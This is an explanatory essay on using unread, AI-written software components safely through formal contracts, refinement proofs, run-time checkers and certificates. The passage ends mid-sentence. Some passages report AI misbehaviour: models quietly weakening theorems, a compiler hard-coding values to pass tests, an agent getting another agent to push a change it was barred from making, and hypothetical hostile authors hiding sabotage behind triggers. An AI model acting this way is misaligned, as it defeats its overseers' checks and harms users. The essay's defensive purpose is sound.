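# When opaque AI-produced components are acceptable behind verified interfaces

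## Using a component that nobody has read

Programmers build large software out of components that each do one job, such as sorting a list or storing records. The rest of the program uses a component without relying on how it works inside. A component is opaque if nobody has read it and understood its inner workings. The term covers ordinary code and learned models, whose workings are long tables of numbers. AI models now write code faster than people can read it, so opaque components are becoming common. One way to handle them is to leave the code unread and prove mathematically that it behaves as it should wherever the rest of the system interacts with it. Computer scientists have been building tools for such proofs since the 1960s, but the proofs took years of expert labour. AI is now reducing that labour. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a verification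 researcher describes how an AI agent finished in about four days a proof comparable to one that had taken months by hand.

### Contracts and proofs

A component's interface is the set of calls, inputs and outputs through which the rest of the system uses it. A specification, or contract, is a precise statement in a formal language of the allowed behaviours at that interface. It usually consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The caller must ensure that the precondition holds before a call. If it does, the component must ensure that the postcondition holds when the call returns.

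Scidonia's *Code Will Become Opaque*, a blog post from a company that makes verification tools, gives the example of a function that moves an amount of money a from a sender to a receiver. Write s and r for the two balances before the call and s' and r' for the balances after it. The contract is then:

```
requires   a ≥ 0   and   s ≥ a
ensures    s' ≥ 0   and   s' + r' = s + r
```

The caller may not try to move a negative amount, or more than the sender has. In return the sender never ends up overdrawn, and no money appears or vanishes. A reader can agree or disagree with these two lines without knowing how the function stores its accounts. (A careful reader might disagree. Nothing in them forces s' = s − a, so a function that moves no money at all also meets the contract.)

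Running the function on a few thousand examples shows only that it met the contract on those examples. To cover every input, a person or an AI model has to write a proof. A proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof. The checker can be small because it does not have to find the proof itself. In Lean, a programming language also used to write proofs, the checker is a few thousand lines long, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Several people have written independent versions of it as a cross-check. If the checker accepts the proof, the code is a refinement of the specification, meaning that the specification allows every behaviour of the code.

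The trusted base is everything that must be right for this guarantee to hold. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* includes the specification and the checker, assuming that a compiler with its own correctness proof turns the code into machine instructions. The hardware and the mathematical model of the machine belong there too. Of these, the specification most obviously needs a human reader. The same post warns that AI models sometimes silently weaken a theorem's statement to make it easier to prove. The checker will accept the weaker theorem because it is true.

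Somebody still has to read the interface, but it is shorter than the full code. *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* describes how the programmer who wrote it asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a fast way to raise a number to a power in SPARK, a language that keeps contracts and code in separate files. The contract required the result to equal that of the obvious slow method, which multiplies by the base repeatedly. The interface came to about a quarter of the code. In a review, the programmer would read only that quarter, then approve the rest after a quick glance to check that the agent had not cheated. Whether a reviewer can skip that glance depends on the kind of cheating they are worried about.

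### The old bargain

Engineers already depend on much that they have not read. Few programmers look at the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. Programmers also use libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, without reading them, and run their programs on chips whose circuits they have never seen. Scidonia argues in a post that AI-written code is another layer of this kind, and that society accepted the trade-off long ago.

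The comparison is good up to a point, but most compilers lack the "strong guarantees" of correct translation that the post attributes to them, at least in the mathematical sense. One exception is CompCert, a C compiler whose proof took about three person-years. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, took about twenty. People trust other compilers for less formal reasons. Many people run the same compiler on very different programs, so its errors tend to be found. Its maintainers are publicly known and have reputations. Although no user has read the whole compiler, someone understands, or once understood, nearly every part of it.

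Even widely used and reviewed code can hide serious bugs. Heartbleed, a bug in the security library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. A component that an AI model has just written may have a single user and no history, and perhaps no person has ever understood any of it. The example of compilers shows that an engineer need not read a component personally, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody needs to read it.

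### What changes when an AI wrote the part

The most visible change is the volume of code. AI generated about a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024 and about three quarters by the time of a later announcement (Jacobs, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes entering Anthropic's main code base rose from 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, or about one every three seconds. Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool (Osmani, 2026, *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*).

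People still read AI-generated code, but often without understanding every detail. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. In it, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and a further 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

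Records from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, are harder to interpret. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at 33,596 changes proposed by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. That number partly reflects which projects allow agents to propose changes. In projects with proposals from both agents and people, the agents' proposals were slightly more likely to get a review (71% against 65%). Among the reviewed proposals, however, humans alone had reviewed 8% of those from agents and 25% of those from people.

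*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of accepted agent changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. That trend is reassuring, but for 40% of agent changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets either more or less scrutiny than people's, depending on whether that counts as an independent review. It seems safe to conclude that a record of human approval is no longer good evidence that a human understood the code.

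The other change is that the component's author might introduce flaws deliberately. A compiler bug is not aimed at anybody, but an AI model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, or an attacker might have tampered with its training data. Companies have begun to plan for this. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's security team treats coding agents as a new type of insider threat. He describes an agent that investigated failures and could read logs and write reports but could not change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted a second agent that could write code and, without being told to, asked it to push the fix. A human review stopped the change. Nothing in the story suggests ill will, but the agent found a way around a limit that its designers had thought was firm.

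### Careless authors and hostile authors

Security engineers have long distinguished accidental errors from those caused by an opponent. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham asked why people keep finding errors in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other, when a typical protocol has only two to five messages. They attributed this to an opponent who can alter the messages at will, so that the designer is in effect programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong" at the worst possible moment. Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, calls the milder case "Murphy's computer", where a program has to cope only with random errors and mistakes. Anderson and Needham's opponent is on the network, but with an opaque component the opponent may be whoever wrote it.

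This gives two threat models. A careless author makes mistakes that are unrelated to anyone's interests or to how the user will check the work. A hostile author knows how the work will be checked and delivers whichever passing implementation best serves its own aims, which need not include hurting anyone.

Random testing works much better against careless authors than hostile ones. If a fault appears on a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/1,000 and n = 10,000, that chance is about 1 in 22,000, so the tests are very likely to catch a careless author's fault of this frequency. But a hostile author can choose p. If the code misbehaves only when its input begins with one particular sequence of 16 bytes, then p = 2⁻¹²⁸, and the probability that 10,000 random tests find the fault is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵.

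A proof rules out this trick because it covers every input, including the 16-byte trigger. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* concludes that "a proof cannot be gamed." That seems right about the theorem but too strong about the component. A careless author who gets past the checker has delivered something like a random pick from all the implementations that meet the contract, while a hostile author has delivered the one that benefits them most. If the author's gain is the user's loss, the user should expect an average implementation from the careless author and the worst one from the hostile author. Under the money-transfer contract, for example, a careless programmer is unlikely to write a function that quietly moves nothing when the sender is one particular account, but a hostile one could, and the proof would still go through.

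Wang reports that between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is decent evidence that machine review catches honest mistakes, but very weak evidence that it catches sabotage, because people undo only the changes whose faults they have noticed. Clinton argues that several review agents, each with a narrow task, do not share blind spots. That is plausible for careless mistakes. But if the author and reviewers are all copies of one model, training may have given them all the same aim to sabotage.

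Assuming a hostile author is useful even if one doubts that current models have hidden aims, because strong pressure to pass a check is enough to produce code that fits the check better than it fits the user's purpose. For example, Anthropic had a team of AI agents write a 100,000-line C compiler, which *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes as containing values hard-coded to satisfy the test suite.

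### A compressor as the running example

A lossless compressor makes data smaller in such a way that the exact original can come back. It consists of two functions, and its contract fits on one line:

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x

A proof of nearly this statement exists for real software. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a compression library used in many other programs, into Lean with very little guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, ran it against the library's existing tests, and then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original at every compression level. The first theorem required the data to be smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), a limit that came from how Claude had built the proof. In the version that Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller sets the limit. In the example here,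 the contract holds for every x with no size limit, an AI model wrote both functions, and nobody has read either.

With the proof in hand, a user knows that the component will never corrupt a file, whoever wrote it. The contract leaves other things open:

- Many different compressed files can unpack to the same x. Could the component use its choice among them to pass hidden data to someone who knows where to look?
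- Does the running time depend on what is in x, so that a person with a stopwatch learns something about it?
- What does the size of the compressed file give away to a person who cannot open it?
- How long can a call take on the worst input, and how much memory can it use up?
- Does the component make anything smaller? A function that hands back x unchanged meets the contract.
- Can the code open a file or a network connection while it runs?

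An expert who is patient enough could look in the code for answers that the contract doesn't give. The alternative is to leave the code unread and either widen the contract or put some other check or barrier around the component. For which properties does a check at the boundary replace reading the code?

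## Why a proof lets the internals stay unread

A proof of refinement can replace reading the code for any property one can judge from a single run at the interface.

A trace is the record of one run at the interface. For the compressor, it lists each call with its input and the result that came back. Write beh(I) for the set of all traces that the implementation I can produce, and beh(S) for the set of traces that the specification S allows. Then I refines S if

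beh(I) ⊆ beh(S)

In words, the code never does anything at the interface that the specification forbids. A trace property, such as "every restored file equals the original", is also a set of traces, P, namely those that meet the requirement. Suppose someone has looked at S and shown that every trace it allows is in P. Then the same holds for I:

1. Take any trace t in beh(I).
2. Since I refines S, t is in beh(S).
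3. Since every trace in beh(S) is in P, t is in P.

These three lines assume only that I refines S. They hold however long or tangled the code is, and even if its author was careless or hostile. A user who later thinks of a new trace property can check it against S without reading the code or redoing the refinement proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI model prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code. This preference seems right for trace properties that follow from the specification.

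Chip designers already rely on this reasoning. Ibex is an open-source processor core that runs RISC-V, an open standard for machine instructions. Its developer, lowRISC, proved that Ibex and a formal specification of RISC-V produce the same memory operations in the same order forever, given equivalent inputs. lowRISC reruns the proof automatically as the design changes, which takes under 45 minutes on a good machine. lowRISC concludes that any security property of RISC-V therefore holds for Ibex. This follows for properties of the sequence of memory operations, with some caveats about instruction fetching, behaviour that the standard leaves open, and the chip's configuration, but not for properties the sequence leaves out, such as how fast the processor performs the operations.

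If traces record only completed calls, a component that never returns has no traces that could violate the specification S, so it refines every specification. To rule out such a component, traces must also record hanging, and S must forbid hanging. Hyperproperties, which compare runs with each other, do not in general carry over from S to an implementation I that refines it.

### A refinement proof for a small compressor

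Run-length encoding is about the simplest lossless compression there is. It replaces each run of equal letters with the letter and a count, so that aaab becomes (a,3)(b,1). Decompression, here called expand, writes each letter out the given number of times. The compressor is a loop:

```
out := empty;  rest := x
while rest is not empty:
    c := first letter of rest
    if the last pair in out is (c, n):  change it to (c, n+1)
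    otherwise:                          add (c, 1) to the end of out
    remove c from the front of rest
return out
```

The contract is expand(compress(x)) = x for every x. The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round the loop. Here it is

expand(out) followed by rest = x

For the input aab, the values develop as follows:

| Times round the loop | out | rest | expand(out) followed by rest |
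|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | aab | aab |
| 1 | (a,1) | ab | aab |
| 2 | (a,2) | b | aab |
| 3 | (a,2)(b,1) | empty | aab |

The table covers only one input. The proof covers all of them by induction on the number of times round the loop:

1. At the start, out is empty and rest is x, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds before some pass through the loop. Whichever branch the program takes, expand(out) gains one c at its end. Then rest loses one c from its front. The two together still spell x, so the invariant holds after the pass as well.
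3. Each pass makes rest one letter shorter, so the loop ends. At that point rest is empty, and the invariant becomes expand(out) = x.

The checker verifies these three steps and the induction that combines them into a statement about every x. Finding the invariant is usually the hard part.

Suppose an author changes the loop so that it sometimes starts a new pair even when the letter repeats. The input aaa might become (a,1)(a,2), depending on the time of day or on something the author wants to hide. Starting a new pair also adds one c to expand(out), so step 2 still works and the contract holds. A user who cares only about getting the file back can ignore the author's reasons.

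But the proof treats n as an ordinary whole number. Suppose the real program stores n in a single byte, which can hold 0 to 255 and goes back to 0 after 255. A run of 256 equal letters then becomes (a,0), which expands to nothing, so the file loses 256 letters. If the mathematical model of the program uses bytes, step 2 fails at n = 255 and the checker rejects the proof. If the model uses unlimited whole numbers, the checker accepts the proof even though the program loses data. beh(I) is always the behaviour of a model of the implementation, so the guarantee applies to the implementation only to the extent that the model matches it.

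### Building with contracts

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers combine proofs about separate components without starting again whenever two of them are connected. Each component has a contract, which consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. Engineers prove that each component meets its own contract, then show that the other components' guarantees satisfy its assumption.

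Consider an archive that compresses a file x and then encrypts it with a key k. To restore the file, it decrypts and then decompresses. Suppose the encryption component handles at most N bytes:

```
requires   length(y) ≤ N
ensures    decrypt(k, encrypt(k, y)) = y
```

The proof that the archive returns the original file needs only the two contracts:

```
decompress(decrypt(k, encrypt(k, compress(x))))
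    = decompress(compress(x))      by the encryption contract
    = x                            by the compression contract
```

The first step is valid only if compress(x) is at most N bytes long, and the compressor's contract doesn't guarantee that. A compressor whose output is a thousand times longer than its input can still meet the round-trip contract. So the archive's proof can't be completed until someone adds a bound to the compressor's contract, such as length(compress(x)) ≤ length(x) + 100, and limits files to N − 100 bytes. The bound has to allow some growth because no lossless compressor can shrink every file. Composing proofs has the useful side effect of exposing missing guarantees, but only those that another component depends on.

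If an AI model later rewrites the compressor, it has to prove that the new version meets the same contract, but the archive's proof doesn't have to change. This is useful when models rewrite components faster than people can follow.

Two components that depend on each other need more care. Suppose A sends only valid messages as long as B does, and B sends only valid messages as long as A does. Induction over time can justify this apparently circular reasoning. If each component's next message is valid whenever all earlier messages were valid, there can be no first invalid message. This argument does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. If A replies once B has replied, and B replies once A has, both can wait forever without breaking either contract.

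This also assumes that components affect each other only through their interfaces. If the compressor can overwrite the memory where the encryption component keeps its key, the archive's proof guarantees little. Either a proof has to show that the compressor does not access that memory, or a sandbox has to prevent it from doing so.

### What the proofs of seL4 and CompCert bought

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and decides what every other program may do, so a bug there can undermine everything else. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof of functional correctness for the seL4 kernel, meaning that the code does what a full description of its intended behaviour requires. The proof shows that the C code refines a detailed executable specification, which in turn refines a more abstract one. Since "is a subset of"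 is transitive, the C code refines the abstract specification too. Each refinement needed a relation between the two levels' data, much like the invariant that tied `out` and `rest` to `x`.

The 2009 proof took a great deal of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The project took 20 person-years, so each person verified roughly two lines of C per working day. The proof also assumed that some things were correct, including the C compiler, the hardware, and the kernel's assembly and start-up code.

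CompCert fills the compiler gap for C programs with a refinement theorem. If the source program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert produces machine code for it, then the source program allows every behaviour of the machine code. A trace property proved for the source therefore also holds for the machine code. CompCert took much less work than seL4, at 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

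The best evidence on whether the proof made the compiler more reliable in practice comes from a study that looked for bugs in C compilers generally. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Csmith avoids constructs to which the C standard gives no fixed meaning, so correct compilers should agree on what each program does. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and settings and compared the checksums. If one differed from the rest, they had probably found a bug, and they didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

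Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. But CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. Some were in the unverified front end, which translated C text into the form where the proof began. Another problem arose in the output of PowerPC instructions. Programs with very large stack frames needed a number too big for a 16-bit field, and CompCert's model of the processor omitted that field's limit. This is the same problem as the one-byte counter, except that the next tool in the chain rejected the bad instruction.

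Researchers using Csmith's random tests found no wrong-code errors in the verified middle of CompCert, whereas other compilers had many bugs in their optimisations. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, they could not find any in the development version as a whole. The proof already covers the rare cases that random tests miss. The Csmith results add independent evidence that CompCert's mathematical model is close enough to reality for the proof to apply in practice.

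### Why proved code is hard to hijack

A component can also become dangerous when an outsider takes it over. In a code injection attack, someone sends data that the program executes as instructions. In a buffer overflow, for instance, input too long for its reserved memory spills into neighbouring memory, where it may replace instructions. Return-oriented programming runs pieces of the program's own code in an order nobody intended, without inserting new code. Because attackers keep inventing variants, a specification that tried to list all such attacks would always be out of date.

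Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that no list is necessary. Let BAD be some behaviour that the specification forbids but that a program in the same language could produce. The argument is then a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some input lets an attacker run any code they like inside the component.
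2. The attacker could then run a program that does BAD.
3. So BAD is in beh(I), although it is not in beh(S).
4. This contradicts the proof that I refines S, so no such input exists.

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might give the exact sum for each request, or might require only that every output be positive. Chlipala claims that proving either one rules out arbitrary code execution, because an attacker who could run arbitrary code could make the service return zero. The same reasoning extends to attacks on stored data or sensor readings. Either the data or readings don't matter to the specification, or tampering with them would violate it, which the proof has ruled out.

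I think the argument is sound for an attacker with complete control, but step 1 assumes a lot.

 

An attacker may be able to run code without controlling what comes out. Consider a service that treats each request as a program, runs it, and raises any result below 1 to 1:

```
answer := max(1, run(request))
```

The service meets the weaker specification because every output is positive, yet it runs any program that anyone sends it. No honest programmer would write this by accident, but a hostile author might. The exact specification is stricter, because the reply to 2 + 3 must be 5 whatever the injected program computes. Even so, the service could run the injected program, discard its result, and return the correct sum. Chlipala's argument therefore rules out only injected code that could break the specification.

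The gap matters most for effects that the model leaves out. Chlipala gives the example of a small networked device proven to meet a specification of the messages it may send. No one can trick that device into joining a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that attack others on command, because the attack would require forbidden messages. If the specification covers only inputs and return values, the proof gives no such protection. Chlipala acknowledges that people writing specifications sometimes overlook a whole category of behavior, such as leaking secrets through timing. The reassurance about learned components also applies only to implementation details of a larger system with a provable specification. Memory can fall outside the model too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean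 runtime underneath it.

The argument has a more basic problem for the compressor, because the contract decompress(compress(x)) = x restricts decompress only on files that compress produced. An attacker would send a malformed file that compress could not have produced, and the contract allows decompress to do anything with it. For the argument to work, the specification must forbid BAD on the inputs the attacker can send. One remedy is to add a requirement that decompress return normally for every string of bytes, with either a file or an error message.

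### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, proved requirements of roughly this kind on a large scale in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs, all written by Claude, of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz tests open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs through a small test program, called the entry point, and watches for crashes.

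The team turned the expected outcomes of existing fuzz tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Each theorem covers every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try a noticeable fraction of them.

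*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both report about 180 million lines of proofs. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but this comparison overstates the achievement because the seL4 team proved that its kernel behaves correctly, while most of these theorems establish far less. Still, it is hard to imagine people writing even a small part of this by hand.

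According to each theorem, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code that stops the program if it is false). The theorem is about a model in which the program runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, does one thing at a time, and contains all its library code in a single file. The model also includes the Linux behaviour that the program depends on.

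A no-crash theorem alone does little to establish that a library gives correct answers. For example, a decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would never crash. But assertions can make the theorem much stronger. If the test program compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output equals the original input, then proving that the assertion never fails proves the round-trip contract for inputs under 64 MB. How much a user learns from one of these theorems depends on which properties the fuzz test asserts.

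The theorems also don't cover functions that the chosen entry points never call. OpenNET lists further risks outside the proofs: concurrent programs, libraries loaded at run time, and faulty hardware. Claude patched bugs along the way, so some theorems describe the repaired code and don't cover older copies. Anthropic could not prove some targets and is publishing only the specifications for those.

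The bugs are good evidence that the theorems rule out some real errors. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. A proof attempt finds such bugs because it gets stuck at the step where the program can go wrong, even if very few inputs trigger the error.

Proofs about compiled code also don't depend on the compiler or a separate model of the source code being correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude restate the code of a software kit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but deny that it settles whether the code is correct. A proof about the Lean version shows that beh(M) ⊆ beh(S) for a model M that Claude wrote, and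 someone still has to show that the real code behaves like M. The library proofs avoid this step because they start from the machine instructions, though the model of the processor and of Linux still has to be correct.

Most users need a different model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different standard C library, loaded at run time. The x86 code is much harder to verify. One routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to verify. The team proved a security property for a complete x86 program, but the proof assumes one specific processor, among other things, and the theorem allows the program to crash before its main part starts. For ARM, Chaudhuri,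 Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, have proved security properties of the Signal messenger's library at the machine-code level.

In a few cases, Anthropic's project also went beyond ruling out crashes. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 programs, all of them known edge cases. As with CompCert and Csmith, a proof connects the code to the formal description, and tests compare the description with actual behaviour.

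Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for zlib's file format. For a decompressor, conforming to the format is a much stronger contract than the round-trip guarantee. Each valid compressed file has exactly one correct output, whichever program made it, so even a hostile author can't choose what the decompressor returns for that file. A compressor can still produce any of many valid files for the same input.

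## Checking each answer instead of the code

A refinement proof covers every run in advance, but somebody has to find it. Often a user doesn't need one, because they only need to know whether a particular answer is right, and a small program can sometimes check that when the answer arrives. Nobody then has to read the component or prove it correct, and the user has to trust only the checker.

For the compressor, the checker unpacks each file immediately after compression and compares the result with the original. If they differ, or if compression saved no space, it stores the original:

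```
store(x):
    y := compress(x)
    if decompress(y) = x and length(y) < length(x):   save 1, then y
    otherwise:                                        save 0, then x

restore(f):
    if f begins with 1:   return decompress(rest of f)
    otherwise:            return rest of f
```

Suppose a time limit also stops calls that never return, and the checker treats them as failures. Then restore(store(x)) = x for every x, whatever compress does. If the saved file begins with 0, restore returns the x that follows. If it begins with 1, the comparison has already confirmed that decompress turns this y into x. The length test also ensures that no file grows by more than the marker. The archive's proof lacked such a bound when it had only the round-trip contract.

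Checking at run time also catches errors that a proof misses because its model is wrong. If the run-length compressor's one-byte counter loses a run of 256 letters, the comparison fails, and the program writes the file to disk uncompressed.

The check implicitly assumes, though, that decompress will do next year what it did today. A hostile author could write one that works correctly only until a certain date. The user can avoid this risk by choosing a decompressor with its own proof, such as the zlib code that Claude proved to follow the format standard, and leaving only compress opaque. Otherwise the user has to keep the exact copy that passed the check and run it without access to a clock or anything else that could change its behaviour.

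The check requires decompressing each stored file once, so a fast decompressor makes it quicker. *The Design, Implementation, and Deployment of a System to Transparently Compress Hundreds...* (Horn, Elkabany and colleagues, 2017) describes Lepton, which the file-storage company Dropbox used to shrink photos losslessly to 77% of their original size on average. Lepton decodes more than nine times faster than the best earlier method with the same compression.

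None of this guarantees that compress is useful. A hostile version could fail every check, and the user would get every file back but save no space, though they could measure that.

### Answers that come with evidence

Compression is easy to check because it has an inverse. For many other problems, the component has to supply a certificate, meaning extra data that lets a simple program check the answer. One such problem is whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user can't tell whether the answer is right. Mehlhorn explains in *Certifying Algorithms* that a certifying program returns either a colouring or a closed loop with an odd number of links. Such a loop rules out a colouring because the colours would have to alternate around it, which is impossible when the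 number of links is odd.

Some certificates prove that no better answer exists. Suppose a component assigns workers to jobs, one each, and claims that 50 assignments is the maximum. Its certificate is a list of 50 items, each a worker or a job, such that every possible pairing includes at least one of them. Each assignment must use at least one item on the list, and no two assignments can share an item, so 51 assignments are impossible. Mehlhorn points out that the user needs to understand why such a list proves the claim, but not why one always exists.

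Mehlhorn sets three requirements for the test W(x, y, w), where x is the input, y is the answer and w is the certificate. A certificate that passes must exist if and only if y is a correct answer to x, it must be easy to prove that passing implies correctness, and the test must be simple to carry out. Studying the checker therefore doesn't help a hostile author get a wrong answer accepted, because no certificate for a wrong answer will pass.

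Mehlhorn and Näher made checking each answer a design principle of LEDA, a large library of algorithms, in 1995. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer later wrote the standard survey of this approach, and *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies it to tools that verify other programs. Because the checkers are small, researchers can prove them correct even when they can't prove the algorithms correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes such proofs for checkers from LEDA.

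The technique has gone furthest with SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy them all. Engineers often set up the conditions so that a solution would be a bug or an attack, and "no solution" is then the answer they hope for. It is also the answer a hostile solver would want to fake. If the solver finds values, anyone can substitute them and see. If it reports that none exist, it has to deliver a proof. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a tiny example:

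```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
5.  x                 using 1, 2
6.  contradiction     using 5, 3, 4
```

Lines 1 to 4 are the problem, and lines 5 and 6 are the proof. For line 5, if x were false, line 1 would make y true, which would break line 2, so x must be true. For line 6, since x is true, line 3 makes y true, which breaks line 4. The numbers on the right identify the lines to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search, even if the solver searched for a long time to find the proof.

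Real proofs are much longer. Philipp's verified checker accepted all 206 proofs in a test collection, the largest of which was 4.6 gigabytes, and on one processor thread it was as fast as the fastest unverified checker. It also rejected all five bogus proofs in an attack test. AI agents wrote both the checker and the proof that it is correct. The same project found errors in five solvers, including two widely used ones that sometimes report "no solution" when there is one, so there is reason to distrust solvers even when nobody hostile wrote them.

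AI-written solvers are already going through such checks. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), a language model rewrites parts of a solver, and the system throws out any version that reports a false solution or whose proof an external checker rejects. The checker was drat-trim, in which Philipp later found an error. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), AI agents evolved a family of solvers that beat the winners of the 2025 SAT Competition, although the agents had seen only the previous year's solvers and problems. A user who wants one reliable answer from such a solver can check the answer's certificate instead of reading the code.

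Certificates also add computing time and development work. Verus, a tool that proves Rust programs correct, relies on thousands of answers from the solver z3. Philipp had the agents' checkers confirm all 3,726 answers for 20 packages, along with the last step of the translation into z3's language. That took about 22 minutes, compared with 23 for Verus itself. Writing a solver that produces certificates can be harder than writing one that only solves problems. *LLM2SMT (2026)* reports that a coding agent built a competitive solver for one type of problem from scratch, but that certificates were the hardest part, needed a lot of human guidance, and still failed on some problems.

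A checker must also get the problem from the user, not from the component. Philipp describes a solver that ignored commands to withdraw earlier conditions. It produced a valid proof that the conditions had no solution, but it had included the withdrawn ones. A correct checker accepted the proof even though the user had posed a different problem. The same danger arises when an AI agent must prove that an action is allowed before taking it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) therefore lets each accepted proof authorise one call, with exactly the tool and input specified in the proved statement.

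### Proof-carrying output

The agent example extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. Under this approach, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the user's safety rules. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) applied this to language models in *Vision Paper*. They had GPT-4 write a function that builds file paths, along with a proof that the path stays inside its permitted folder, and its first attempt passed.

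*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a proof for each answer instead of for the program that produces it. A named authority publishes a test φ that a computer can always decide. An AI system receives signed inputs x and returns an answer y with a machine-checkable proof that φ(x, y) = 1. Before acting on y, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the answer, the proof, the time and the checker's version in a ledger that nobody can later edit. An auditor can then establish what the user relied on. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendation systems.

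The proof is more useful when finding an answer is much harder than checking one. It adds less for tax rules, which usually fix a single amount for given inputs, because a trusted program could often just calculate that amount. Avni and colleagues also exclude free-form prose, the truth of the inputs and the correctness of φ. These exclusions cover a large part of what people ask language models to do.

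The user may not be allowed to see all the data that the proof needs. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes short cryptographic certificates for an agent's actions. The user can check a certificate without repeating the agent's computation and, in some versions, without seeing its private data.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Some answers need no certificate because a random test is good enough. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a famous one in the 1970s. Suppose a component receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns C, which it claims is their product. The user picks a column r of n random zeros and ones and tests whether

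A(Br) = Cr

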